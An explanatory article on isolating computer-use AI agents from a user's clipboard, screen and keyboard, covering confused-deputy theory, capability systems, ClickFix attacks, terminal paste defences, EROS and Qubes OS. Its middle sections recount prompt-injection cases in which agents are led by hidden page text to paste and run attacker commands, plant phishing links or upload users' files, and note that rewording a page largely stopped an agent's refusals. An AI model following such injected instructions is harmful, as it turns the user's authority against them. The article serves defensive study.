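# Separating AI agents from the user's clipboard, screen and input devices

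## What a desktop program can see and do, and what a capability is

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools or operating software. Some agents reach other software through programming interfaces. Others operate ordinary applications through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, which is called computer use. Computer use lets an agent operate almost any program, including old ones that have no programming interface. It can also put the agent on the same desktop where people read their mail, type passwords and keep unfinished work.

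Most desktop operating systems were built on the assumption that a program acts for the person who started it. A game and a password manager run under the same user account, and on a traditional desktop either one can copy the screen, read the clipboard and send keystrokes to the other's windows. X11, Linux's older window system, is the clearest example. Malware has exploited this kind of access for decades. AI agents add a new risk because the text an agent reads can change what it does. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or other material that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions.

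Developers can respond by supervising what an agent does or by limiting what it can reach. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* says the company has put most of its effort into limits because training and filters shape only what a model tends to do. It reports that on one benchmark, attackers still got past Claude Opus 4.7 in 5–6% of cases after a hundred adaptive attempts. In the strictest designs, an agent starts with no access to the screen, clipboard or keyboard. It then receives access through grants, each a specific permission with a scope and a duration.

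### From screenshot to keystroke

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, describes the steps. The developer's application sends Claude the user's request and a list of tools. Claude responds with one or more tool calls, such as a click at certain coordinates, text to type and a screenshot. The application carries out the calls in order and returns the results, including the screenshot as an image. Claude examines the image and sends more calls. The cycle repeats until Claude answers without calling a tool or the application reaches its limit on rounds.

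Claude acts on the desktop only through the developer's application, which can refuse any click or ask the user first. Anthropic advises developers who want the user's confirmation to ask before each call, because a batch of calls can complete a multistep action in a single round.

An agent of this kind has to see the application it is working in and send input to it, but the standard tools give it much more access than that. The `screenshot` tool captures the full display, including every window on it. The `type` tool sends text to the current keyboard focus, meaning whichever window would receive the user's next keystroke, and the call has no field for specifying the intended window. Clicks carry only pixel coordinates, so if a dialog opens between the screenshot and the click, the click may land on the dialog.

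None of the 17 tools in Anthropic's toolset reads the clipboard or records the user's typing. But the agent can still see what is on the clipboard by pressing Ctrl+V in a text field and taking a screenshot. Claude also typically works with a separate tool that runs shell commands, and on the user's own machine one such command can print the clipboard. An agent can therefore sometimes keep a capability after the tool for it is removed. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) addresses this with a scheme that ties each registered route, whether graphical interface, command line, script or programming interface, to its effect. The paper also cites HarnessSecurity-Bench, a benchmark that reports other paths through permitted tools after a restriction has blocked a native command.

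Anthropic advises running the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and keeping account logins away from it. This removes much of the danger by containing the damage from a bad action but, as Huang, Asch and colleagues observe in *TClone* (2026), it also cuts the agent off from the user's real working state. For example, the spreadsheet that needs filling in and the browser with the right login are on the user's own machine.

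### What an attacker gains from each power

Four powers matter most on a desktop: reading keystrokes, capturing the screen, reading and writing the clipboard, and injecting input (sending synthetic keystrokes or clicks). Conventional malware has long used all four, and MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues them.

A program that records keystrokes can capture passwords, which a screenshot would miss because password fields show dots. The attacker may have to wait a long time for the user to log in to anything. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1056.001 Keylogging* reports that some attackers shorten the wait by clearing the browser's cookies so that users have to enter their passwords again.

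Screen capture records whatever is visible, such as messages, account balances or a one-time login code. It seldom takes special tools. MITRE's *Screen Capture* lists ordinary utilities and system functions that can do it, including `screencapture` and `xwd`. A computer-use agent can expose what is on the screen even without an attack, because the application sends each screenshot to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, everything on the display leaves the machine.

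Programs can both read the clipboard and write to it. People copy passwords and account numbers through the clipboard, and malware can steal them by reading it. MITRE's *Clipboard Data* (2017) includes a program, CosmicDuke, that copied the clipboard's contents every 30 seconds. Malware can sometimes do more harm by changing the contents. The banking malware Metamorfo watches for a cryptocurrency wallet address and replaces it with the attacker's, so that the user pastes the wrong address and pays the attacker. MITRE considers the technique hard to prevent because it abuses a normal feature of the system, but that assessment assumes the usual desktop and would change for a system that refuses clipboard access by default.

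Injected input is the broadest of the four powers, since it lets a program do what the user could do by hand. MITRE's *Input Injection* (2025) describes attackers who open a command interpreter with a keyboard shortcut, type a script into it and run it. In one attack on bank customers, the malware waited until the user visited a bank's site, then opened the browser's developer console, pasted in code from the clipboard and ran it, which let it replace account numbers during a transaction. The criminal group FIN7 used USB devices that acted as keyboards and typed commands to download its malware. An attacker who can run commands can often gain the other three powers as well, because a command can start a key recorder or read the clipboard.

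A program that can produce synthetic clicks can also approve its own permission requests, so a permission dialog that accepts such clicks offers no protection against it. The mobile entry in MITRE's catalogue, likewise titled *Input Injection*, records that the phone malware Riltok made itself the default handler for text messages by clicking the appropriate places on the screen.

### The confused deputy

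Unlike malware, which is written to do harm, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is a legitimate program that uses the access its user gave it to serve the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named this failure in 1988, using a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. It also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

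Hardy could not find a faulty line of code or an obvious check to add. Rejecting names in the compiler's own directory would have blocked users who had legitimate reasons to write there, and a special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who licensed it, and had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

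The general term is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if it judges the person worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The program cannot specify that the file should be opened only if the person who named it had the right to open it.

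An agent in a user's login session is in the same position as the compiler. Huang and colleagues call ambient authority a central problem of computer use, because the agent often inherits access to everything the user's account can reach, including browser cookies, the keys that open remote servers, private files and internal services. A web page then only has to name a target, because the agent already has the user's authority to act on it. Screen-based agents also have to infer from pixels what they are about to click, whereas the compiler received an exact file name. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) extends Hardy's problem to agents that misperceive the interface and so carry out a privileged action that nobody intended.

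The traditional remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and which security courses still teach. As quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, it holds that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Huang and colleagues measured how far a computer-use agent's access exceeds what it uses. They ran tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in real applications, on a machine that exposed more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system's core) and over 100,000 files. The agent used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny share of the files, and so did a person doing the same tasks. Their count leaves out windows and clipboard reads, so it is only indirect evidence about the four desktop powers.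 Still, it is hard to think of an office task that requires seeing every open window.

### Capabilities, and settings that borrow the name

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. The idea goes back to the shared computers of the 1960s. One 1965 design gave each computation a list whose entries each pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program referred to an object by its position on the list, so it had no way to request an object that wasn't listed.

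With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would hold one reference to its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would write each kind of output through the matching reference. The user could not pass it a reference to the billing file without already having one, and knowing the file's name would not help. Programmers can get this effect on an ordinary Unix system with a file descriptor, the number that identifies a file a program has opened. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only the resulting descriptor.

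Anyone who grants access needs a way to end it. Miller and colleagues use a construction from 1974 to answer critics' frequent objection that capabilities cannot be revoked. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She gives him a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps the switch that turns the forwarder off. Once she uses the switch, Bob's reference no longer reaches Carol, and neither does any copy he has passed on.

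They note that without ambient authority a program can keep its authorities apart, but a badly written one can still mix them up, for instance by trying every capability it holds until one works. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition, for programming languages, of what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

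Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by programmers sympathetic to the capability approach, advises readers not to let the word "capabilities" mislead them and to concentrate on the underlying ideas. Linux users, for example, may know the word from "POSIX capabilities", a fixed set of flags that an administrator can attach to a program. One flag, CAP_CHOWN, lets the program change the owner of any file on the system. The flag does not refer to a specific file, and the program does not select it when it acts. Miller and colleagues compare such mechanisms on seven properties, four of which bear directly on agents.

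| Mechanism | Naming a resource conveys the right to it | The program selects which right it uses | Each running program can hold its own rights | Rights can cover a single, newly created resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix file permissions | No | No | No | Yes |
| POSIX capabilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unix file descriptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Object capabilities (references, as in Hardy's later systems) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

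Least privilege requires both of the last two properties, so neither file permissions nor POSIX flags can provide it alone. On the desktop, a setting that allows an application to record the screen resembles CAP_CHOWN if it covers every window, including those opened later. A reference to one window, which the application holds because the user picked that window, is much closer to a capability.

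Anthropic ran into the difference with Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine and lets it contact only approved internet domains, which had to include Anthropic's own. Someone prepared a file containing hidden instructions and the access key to an attacker's account. Claude read the file, followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the user's folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's domain. The company now thinks of an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", since it exposes every function the domain offers. The entry was not a capability in Hardy's sense, because it permitted a destination but let the attacker choose which account there would receive the files. Anthropic now ties the destination to the account with a proxy that passes requests to its domain only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token.

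### The trusted path

People grant access, so the system must verify that a "yes" came from the user, and the user must be able to tell that the question came from the system. A trusted path is a channel between user and system that no application can imitate or intercept. Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows is an example, because ordinary programs cannot capture that key combination.

The term "trusted path" is used in the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers. *Method for executing trusted-path commands* (2005), a patent application, describes a mechanism that only the user or the trusted part of the system can activate, and notes that the Orange Book requires one from security class B2 upward. The application also explains that the trusted part of a system generally cannot ensure that other software displays information faithfully. A program could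 draw a convincing fake permission dialog or misreport what a real one is about. Computer-use agents make securing input just as pressing, since they click buttons as part of their normal work. If the system treats an agent's clicks as the user's, the agent can approve its own requests.

### One task and four questions

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a revenue figure from a web page into a spreadsheet. While the agent works, the user types a password in another window. A terminal, the window where people type commands for the computer to run, is still open from earlier. The bottom of the web page has instructions in tiny type for AI agents to switch to the terminal, enter a certain command and press Return.

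Four questions establish how well a given system separates the agent from the user:

1. Can the agent read the keystrokes of the password?
2. Can it see the password window?
3. Can it read the clipboard?
4. Can it get text into the terminal?

On a traditional desktop, an agent may share the user's session, the logged-in environment with its processes, windows and clipboard. Every full screenshot then includes the password window, though the password itself probably shows as dots. The screenshot and mouse tools don't capture the user's keystrokes, but if the agent can also run shell commands, it can start a program that records them wherever the window system allows that, as X11 does. The agent can also use the clipboard, so if the user has just copied the password from a password manager, pressing Ctrl+V pastes it into the spreadsheet in plain text. The agent can also reach the terminal with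 one click.

Input can go to the wrong program even without an attack. If the user clicks on the terminal while the agent is typing, the revenue figure goes to the terminal. If the agent clicks on the spreadsheet while the user is typing, the rest of the password ends up in a cell.

Under a strict capability design, the agent would hold two references, one for reading the web page and one for writing to a single cell. The answer to all four questions would then be no. The hidden instructions would still reach the agent, but it would lack the references needed to carry them out. They could still make it enter a false figure in the cell, because its job requires write access there.

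This protection limits what the agent can do and takes up the user's attention. An agent confined to one page and one cell cannot notice an error message in another window, or follow a link to the table with the correct figure, unless somebody grants it more access. The user has to decide on each extra grant, and people who face many such requests tend to approve them without reading them, which is known as permission fatigue.

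## How commands get pasted into terminals, and how terminals defend themselves

It matters whether an agent can get text into a terminal, because that text can run programs with all the authority of the user's account. The terminal window runs a shell, a program that reads a line of text and runs it as a command when a Return arrives. Pasted text reaches the shell through the same channel as typed text. Unless the terminal adds a marker to pasted text, the shell receives identical characters either way, and a line break in the pasted text has the same effect as the Return key. Even one short line can fetch a longer program from the internet and start it.

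In pastejacking, a script on a web page puts a command on the clipboard that differs from the text shown on the screen. The person finds out only after pasting, and if the command ends in a line break, it may already be running.

### ClickFix

Criminals have turned this into a routine fraud called ClickFix, which Eclectic Light's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) traces to attacks on Windows in early 2024. The victim lands on a page with a fake error message or a fake CAPTCHA. Clicking a button on the page runs a script that copies a disguised command to the clipboard. The page then tells the victim to "fix" the problem by opening a terminal or the Windows Run dialog, pasting, and pressing Return. Recorded Future (2026) notes that some versions use no script and have victims copy the command themselves.

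ClickFix does not need a software flaw. Email filters and browser sandboxes look for malicious downloads, but according to Netskope's *ClickFix*, the attack gets around them because users run the command themselves. *No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026) points out that on a Mac the attack can also bypass Gatekeeper and notarization, Apple's checks on downloaded software.

Attackers now use a wider range of stories. *ESET Threat Report H1 2026* (Kropáč, 2026) describes a spread from fake human checks to AI-themed help pages, browser extensions and cloud logins. Objective-See, a non-profit that publishes Mac security tools, describes a case where North Korean attackers invited people to a video meeting with a supposed chief executive. The "executive" said there was a problem with the victim's audio and had the victim run troubleshooting commands to fix it.

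Several large vendors now rank ClickFix among the main ways attackers get into computers. Microsoft's Defender Experts team hunts for intrusions on customers' networks. In 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which the team examined how an attacker first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Microsoft (2026) lists ClickFix-style tricks among the techniques that remain effective. Palmer's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (2026) reports that the security company ReliaQuest calls ClickFix the leading method of delivering malware.

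The Slovak security company ESET (2026) recorded 108% more ClickFix detections in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year. That followed an earlier rise of 517% since the second half of 2024, which TechRadar's *ClickFix fake error message malware spikes over 500%* also attributes to ESET. These figures count what one company's products catch, so they can rise because the products improve as well as because attacks increase. They don't show how many people pasted the command. Netskope's running tracker ranks ClickFix first worldwide but also shows a 31% fall from one period to the next.

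### When the visitor is an agent

A computer-use agent can carry out every step of ClickFix without human help. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this at a workshop in May 2025 and described the tests in Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*. Rehberger built a page modelled on the criminal version and sent an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet to it. The agent clicked a button that copied a command to the clipboard, then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it.

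Claude seldom refused. Rehberger suspected that the refusals occurred because the page resembled a human-verification test, which Anthropic trains Claude to hand to the user. Rewording the page to weaken the resemblance almost eliminated the refusals, so having learned to stop at one kind of page gave the agent little protection once the page looked different.

Another version of the test did not use the clipboard. The command appeared on the page as ordinary text, with a request to type it into the terminal, and this also worked well. Taking away the agent's clipboard would therefore not have stopped the attack. Rehberger gives no success rates, and the model is now old, so the tests show that the attack can work but are weaker evidence of how often it would work on current agents. Rehberger recommends isolating the machine, restricting its network access and monitoring it, and adds that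 people often forget that an isolated machine may still hold source code or access keys worth stealing.

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the agent clicks and types in the user's browser "just as you would". Within days a user had demonstrated clipboard injection against it. Fortune (2025) describes buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. When the agent clicked one, the button copied a phishing link to the user's clipboard. HotHardware's *OpenAI ChatGPT Browser Atlas Already Pwned In Alarming Security Jailbreak* reports that this happened without the user noticing or the agent detecting it. If the user later pasted the link and opened it, an attacker could steal data such as login credentials and credit card numbers, according to Android Authority's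 *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025).

In Rehberger's test the agent both clicked and pasted, whereas with Atlas the agent only clicked and the user, who had no reason to distrust their own clipboard, was left to paste. If the planted text had been a command, it would have gone into the next terminal the user pasted into. An agent that shares a clipboard with a user can therefore endanger them without ever touching a terminal.

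OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, responded to concerns about prompt injection in Atlas with a long statement, which Willison (2025) called the most detailed account yet in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey described systems for detecting attack campaigns and two features for users, logged-out mode and Watch Mode. In logged-out mode the agent works without the user's account credentials, which limits what it can do with the user's accounts but does not by itself give it a separate clipboard. Watch Mode helps keep the user aware and in control while the agent is on a sensitive site. Fortune (2025) reported that by December OpenAI was saying some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay. The company now uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker that looks for working injections before criminals find them.

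AI browsers have since become common at work. They are used daily at more than 40% of the organisations in Microsoft's data, according to the company's summary of its annual security report (Microsoft, 2026). In an analysis from May 2026, AI browsers were the first point of infection in incidents involving 57 families of malware. That figure doesn't separate incidents in which an agent was hijacked from those in which a person downloaded something harmful in the same browser.

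### How often injections succeed

Tests published in 2026 report attack success rates from under 1% to over 95%. Much of the spread comes from how many tries the attacker gets and whether they can change the text after a failure.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in web content, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. It began each task with a fixed injection and then revised it in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all, stopping when an automatic check confirmed that the attack had reached its goal. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks. With revision, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest rates with fixed injections (0.6%) and the highest with revised ones (95%). An agent's resistance to a fixed list of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an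 attacker who keeps trying.

The benchmark also separates attacks that only alter the agent's answer from attacks that make it change something in an application. The second kind is closer to pasting a command into a terminal, and the better models resisted it far more often. The revised attacks got Sonnet 5 to change something on 8% of these tasks, compared with 41% for altered answers. The rate of such changes was 29% for GPT-5.5 and 59–91% for the other five models.

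*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that covered computer use, coding and other tool use. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Across all three settings together, the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants had the advantage of seeing the agent's full conversation, but an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met a test of concealment.

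These rates aren't directly comparable with the much higher ones from *BrowseSafe++*, because they count successful attempts, while *BrowseSafe++* counts tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 64 would work about 27% of the time. At 8.5%, at least one would almost certainly work. Real attempts aren't independent, and the two projects tested different attacks, but a small rate per attempt can still become a large risk for someone whose agent visits hostile pages every day.

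Attackers can also reuse an attack on different models. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training method than on its general ability, so a more capable model is not automatically safer to use with a terminal.

Newer models resist conventional injections very well. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as tool-calling agents on two existing benchmarks. Attacks with a fixed target succeeded on the first try at most 4.2% of the time. The paper also tested near-target attacks, which aim for an outcome close to the one the user wanted. Those that aimed only for an incorrect result succeeded on the first try in 3–17% of cases and within three tries in up to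 43%. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rates, but on the benchmark where it did worse, these attacks still succeeded within three tries in 16.5% of cases. Attacks that aimed for a harmful result succeeded within three tries in at most 21% of cases for any model. The false revenue figure in the spreadsheet example would count as an incorrect result, which limits on the agent's access can't prevent.

Anthropic reports 5–6% for Claude Opus 4.7, well below the 31% for Sonnet 5 in *BrowseSafe++*. The models and the benchmarks both differ, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone.

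### Defences at the receiving end

Browsers, shells and operating systems each have some protection against hostile pastes. The designers of these protections assumed that an attacker might trick the user, but that the user would be a person doing their own clicking and typing.

Browsers restrict when a page can write to the clipboard. Safari and Firefox allow it only right after a user gesture, such as a click or a key press. Chrome also allows it without a gesture if the page already has permission. To read the clipboard, a page usually also needs the user to accept a permission prompt or click a small paste button. These rules stop many pages from quietly replacing the clipboard's contents while the user is doing something else. They do little against ClickFix, because the victim's click on the fake test counts as a user gesture.

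An agent's click also satisfies the rule. Browsers can distinguish a click faked by a page's own script from one that arrives through the operating system or the browser's automation interface. Agents' clicks arrive the second way, so the browser treats them as the user's. This is why the button in Rehberger's test could write to the clipboard.

Shells have a defence called bracketed paste. When a shell turns it on, the terminal puts one marker before pasted text and another after it. The shell can then keep the text between the markers on the command line for editing, so a line break in it doesn't run a command. The user sees the command and has to press Return to run it. Recent versions of bash and zsh, two widely used shells, turn bracketed paste on by default. The terminal also has to remove any closing marker hidden in the pasted text, or the shell will treat whatever follows it as typed.

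Bracketed paste is most useful against accidents. If an agent and a person are working on the same desktop and a paste lands in the wrong window, the text waits on the command line until someone presses Return. It doesn't stop a ClickFix victim or an agent from following instructions to press Return. It also has no effect on typed text. When an agent's typing tool sends a command followed by a line break, the terminal adds no markers and the shell runs the command immediately.

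Apple added a paste warning to its Terminal in March 2026 with macOS 26.4. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reproduces the alert, which is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and lists chat agents among the places where scammers' instructions commonly appear. The warning depends on where the text came from, not on what it contains. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026) quotes findings that Terminal checks whether the application that filled the clipboard is on a list of 74, and that even "hello world" can trigger the alert.

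According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, the warning appears only if the user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools, and the text comes from one of the listed applications, which include popular browsers and mail and messaging programs. There is also a 24-hour grace period after a new Mac's first setup. These conditions limit permission fatigue, since people who use Terminal regularly would soon learn to dismiss an alert that appeared on every paste. People who never use Terminal still see the alert when someone may be trying to deceive them.

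The same conditions make the warning poorly suited to agents. Programmers are likely to have both developer tools and an agent, and they get no warning. On other Macs, an agent that opens Terminal for legitimate work would presumably reset the 30-day count and so suppress the warning. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes a "Paste Anyway" button that lets people who are certain of the source override the warning, but does not specify whether the button accepts synthetic clicks. If it does, an agent that has accepted the page's instructions could click it too.

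macOS 26.4 has a separate protection that applies after someone pastes a command into any terminal program, including those from other companies. Apple's malware scanner, XProtect, monitors the processes that the command starts. It checks the network addresses they use against a list of known malicious sites, watches for behaviour typical of malware, and can block what it recognises. This should work equally well if an agent pasted the command. XProtect may miss a command that uses a new server and ordinary system tools, because it can resemble routine administration. Apple describes this protection only for pasted commands.

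| Defence | If a person pastes the command | If an agent pastes it | If an agent types it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser gesture rule | The person's click satisfies it | The agent's click satisfies it | Does not apply |
| Bracketed paste | The command waits for the person's Return | The command waits for the agent's Return | Does not apply |
| Apple's paste warning | Warns people who rarely use Terminal | Same conditions; the agent may be able to override it | Does not apply |
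| Apple's command blocking | Blocks known sources and suspicious behaviour | Works in the same way | Apple describes it only for pastes |

macOS already collects much of the information that a finer rule would need. Wardle took the new protection apart in a virtual machine and found that the system generates an event for each paste, which a security program can allow or refuse. The event contains the application that supplied the text, the application that will receive it, and the text itself. In Wardle's test it showed a command passing from Safari to Terminal. A rule that let an agent paste from the browser into a spreadsheet but never into a terminal could be built on these fields.

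Apple reserves the event for software with a private entitlement, so other companies can't use it. Wardle's own tool, BlockBlock, instead has to watch the keyboard across the whole session for Command+V, a power that a careful design would withhold from ordinary programs. Also, none of the event fields Wardle identified records whether a person or a program pressed the keys. Two fields are still unexplained, but on present evidence a rule based on the event would have to treat the user and the agent alike.

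Such a rule would not stop typed commands anyway, as Rehberger's second test showed. Stopping them requires controlling where the agent can type, and some agent products now restrict typing into terminals for this reason. Preventing the Atlas attack requires a different measure, a clipboard that the agent does not share with the user.

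## EROS and Qubes OS, where windows share nothing by default

Two systems older than computer-use agents already control where a program can send text and keep its clipboard separate from the user's. In 2004, the window system of EROS, a research operating system from Johns Hopkins University, isolated every program from every other. Qubes OS, from 2012, runs groups of ordinary programs in separate virtual machines to isolate the groups from each other, and people use it for daily work.

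### One session per program

*Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces the weakness of ordinary desktops to the Xerox Alto, an early workstation whose designers assumed that all programs were friendly. X11 and Microsoft Windows inherited this assumption. When a program requests the clipboard's contents, an X11 server cannot check whether the user has done anything to authorise a paste. The EROS designers started with complete isolation and added only the connections that people expect from a desktop.

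The display server owns the screen, keyboard and mouse. A program needs a capability called a Session to put anything on the screen. It uses the Session to create windows, and the server tracks which Session owns each one. Holding the capability is sufficient authorization, so the server doesn't check a password. A program with one Session cannot refer to windows owned by other Sessions.

Small helper processes pass each keyboard and mouse event to the display server, which normally delivers it only to the session that owns the target window. A program therefore doesn't receive keystrokes meant for another program's window. It can't fake them either, because the helpers deliver events through capabilities that ordinary programs don't hold.

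Each program draws its windows in its own memory and gives the server read-only access to it. The server then copies the pixels to the screen. The design has no operation that lets one session observe another, so a program cannot take a screenshot of the full display.

The isolation holds even between a program and the programs it starts. For example, a desktop shell can open an application inside one of its own windows. The shell gives the application a capability called a SessionCreator, which the application uses to make its own Session. The application can first check that the SessionCreator comes from the display server. Since the shell never holds the new Session, it can't watch the application's input or insert a deceptive window into that Session, but it can end the application's Session by ending its own.

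### Cut and paste on the user's action

On a conventional desktop, a program that cuts text notifies the display server, which then notifies every other program that has registered for clipboard updates. In EROS, the destination program receives no information about the cut until the user pastes, so the server has to verify that the user actually pasted.

The server can easily recognise a keyboard shortcut as authorisation, because it receives Ctrl+V before any program does. Menus are harder, because the application draws them and the server can't identify which pixels form the word "Paste". The application therefore lays an invisible window over the menu item. When the pointer enters that window, the server shows a special cursor, and it treats releasing the mouse button there as authorisation. A hostile program might try to move the invisible window under the pointer just as the user clicks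 on something else, so the server ignores the click unless the special cursor has been visible for a minimum time.

The server then sets up a one-way transfer. The source program writes its data into a new memory region, the server freezes the region so that neither side can change it, and the receiver gets a capability to it. Programs usually negotiate over the format of pasted data, which would let the receiver send signals back to the source. In EROS, the source supplies a converter that the operating system has cut off from outside communication, and the receiver requests the format it needs from the converter.

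The server normally reports mouse movement only to the window where the user pressed the button, so drag and drop needs an exception. Once the source program declares a drag, the server also notifies the windows that the pointer crosses, and it tells both the source and the destination when the user releases the button. The server can withhold these notices from any window that a security policy bars from receiving the data. The prototype had a place for such a policy, but the one installed allowed everything.

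### Labels that a program cannot fake

A program that can't read other programs' keystrokes can still try to trick the user into typing a password into its own window. Shapiro and colleagues accept that a program can copy any border or label, since it controls every pixel inside its window. The display server therefore gives the window in use a bright border and dims all the others. If a program draws a fake password window inside its own window and dims the rest, the bright border still surrounds the program's real window.

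The server also draws the title bars, in a built-in font, and reserves a strip at the bottom of the screen for labels. When a trusted program such as the password prompt is active, the server tints every other window red and marks the strip. This is EROS's trusted path, which the design needs only for logging in and for entering passwords or the passphrases that unlock encryption keys. The Save As dialog doesn't need it, because a program can draw a perfect copy of the dialog but only the real one holds a capability to the user's files.

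The EROS window system has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, including two display drivers. Shapiro and colleagues put that at about a tenth the size of Trusted X, an earlier secure version of X11, and 2–5% the size of X11 itself. The isolation depends on this code being correct, and 4,500 lines is short enough for a reviewer to read. The code is small partly because programs do their own drawing and handle their own fonts instead of leaving that work to the server.

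There is much less evidence about speed and ease of use. The team had not tuned the system and published no timings. They reported no noticeable slowness in demonstrations to DARPA, the US defence research agency, and expected acceptable speed because Apple's Quartz used a similar design. In their one usability test, a four-year-old drew a picture in a paint program. They described the test with some humour and called it inconclusive. Few common applications ran on EROS at the time, so the claim that users lose no apparent functionality was never tested on ordinary office work. A hostile program could also still exhaust the server's memory by opening enough windows.

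### Qubes OS: a separate machine for each kind of work

Qubes OS avoids the shortage of applications by running existing ones unchanged. It uses Xen to run several virtual machines, called qubes, on one computer and divides the user's work among them. A user might have one qube for work, one for email, a "vault" for passwords and a disposable one for opening suspicious links. A privileged machine called dom0 manages the others and, by default, runs the desktop where all their windows appear together.

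Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* describes how a qube's windows reach the user's desktop. Each qube runs its own X11 server, which draws into memory instead of onto a real screen and has only a virtual keyboard and mouse. The GUI daemon, a program in dom0, opens a matching window on the real desktop for each window in the qube and fills it with pixels from the qube's memory. The system checks that the memory belongs to that qube, so an attacker can't forge a request to display another qube's contents.

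The GUI daemon passes keystrokes to a qube only while one of that qube's windows has focus. A program in one qube can't read what the user types into another or send it keystrokes or clicks.

Programs in the same qube share one X11 server and have no such protection from each other, so the separation users get depends on how finely they divide their work among qubes.

The GUI daemon and the window manager in dom0 mark every window with its origin. Each has a frame in the colour chosen for its qube, and its title begins with the qube's name in square brackets. Even menus, which usually have no frame, get a coloured line two pixels wide. Qubes OS's *Introduction* calls the frames "unforgeable", but the security record is a little weaker than that:

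- In 2018, Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin #39* (2018) disclosed that a qube could produce a window with white borders instead of its own colour.
- Qubes OS's *QSB-073* (2021) described a way to push some sides of the frame off the screen. A separate limit on the window's size prevented an attacker from hiding all four.
- A bug in Qubes OS's *QSB-104* (2024) involved colour values that wrapped around when they exceeded their range, so that a yellow pixel could come out green.

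The frames also work only if people notice them. Ura Design's *Qubes OS Usability Audit* found that text was hard to read because the old colours had too little contrast, and it replaced them.

A participant in the mailing-list thread *Window information from guests* (2016) counted about 3,800 lines of code in the Qubes GUI daemon, close to the figure for EROS. But the separation also depends on Xen, the processor and everything in dom0, including a full desktop environment. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, attributed 87 of 109 Qubes security bulletins to Xen, processors or other components that the project did not write. These counts cover published flaws and don't measure how often anyone broke in.

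### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the web page with the revenue figure is open in a browsing qube and the spreadsheet is in a work qube. Following Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text*, the user moves the figure in four steps:

1. The user selects the figure and presses Ctrl+C, which puts it on the browsing qube's own clipboard.
2. With the browser still in focus, the user presses Ctrl+Shift+C. The GUI daemon in dom0 catches this combination, requests the text from the browsing qube and stores it on a global clipboard. A notification shows the number of bytes.
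3. The user clicks on the spreadsheet and presses Ctrl+Shift+V. The daemon sends the text to the work qube's clipboard and wipes the global one.
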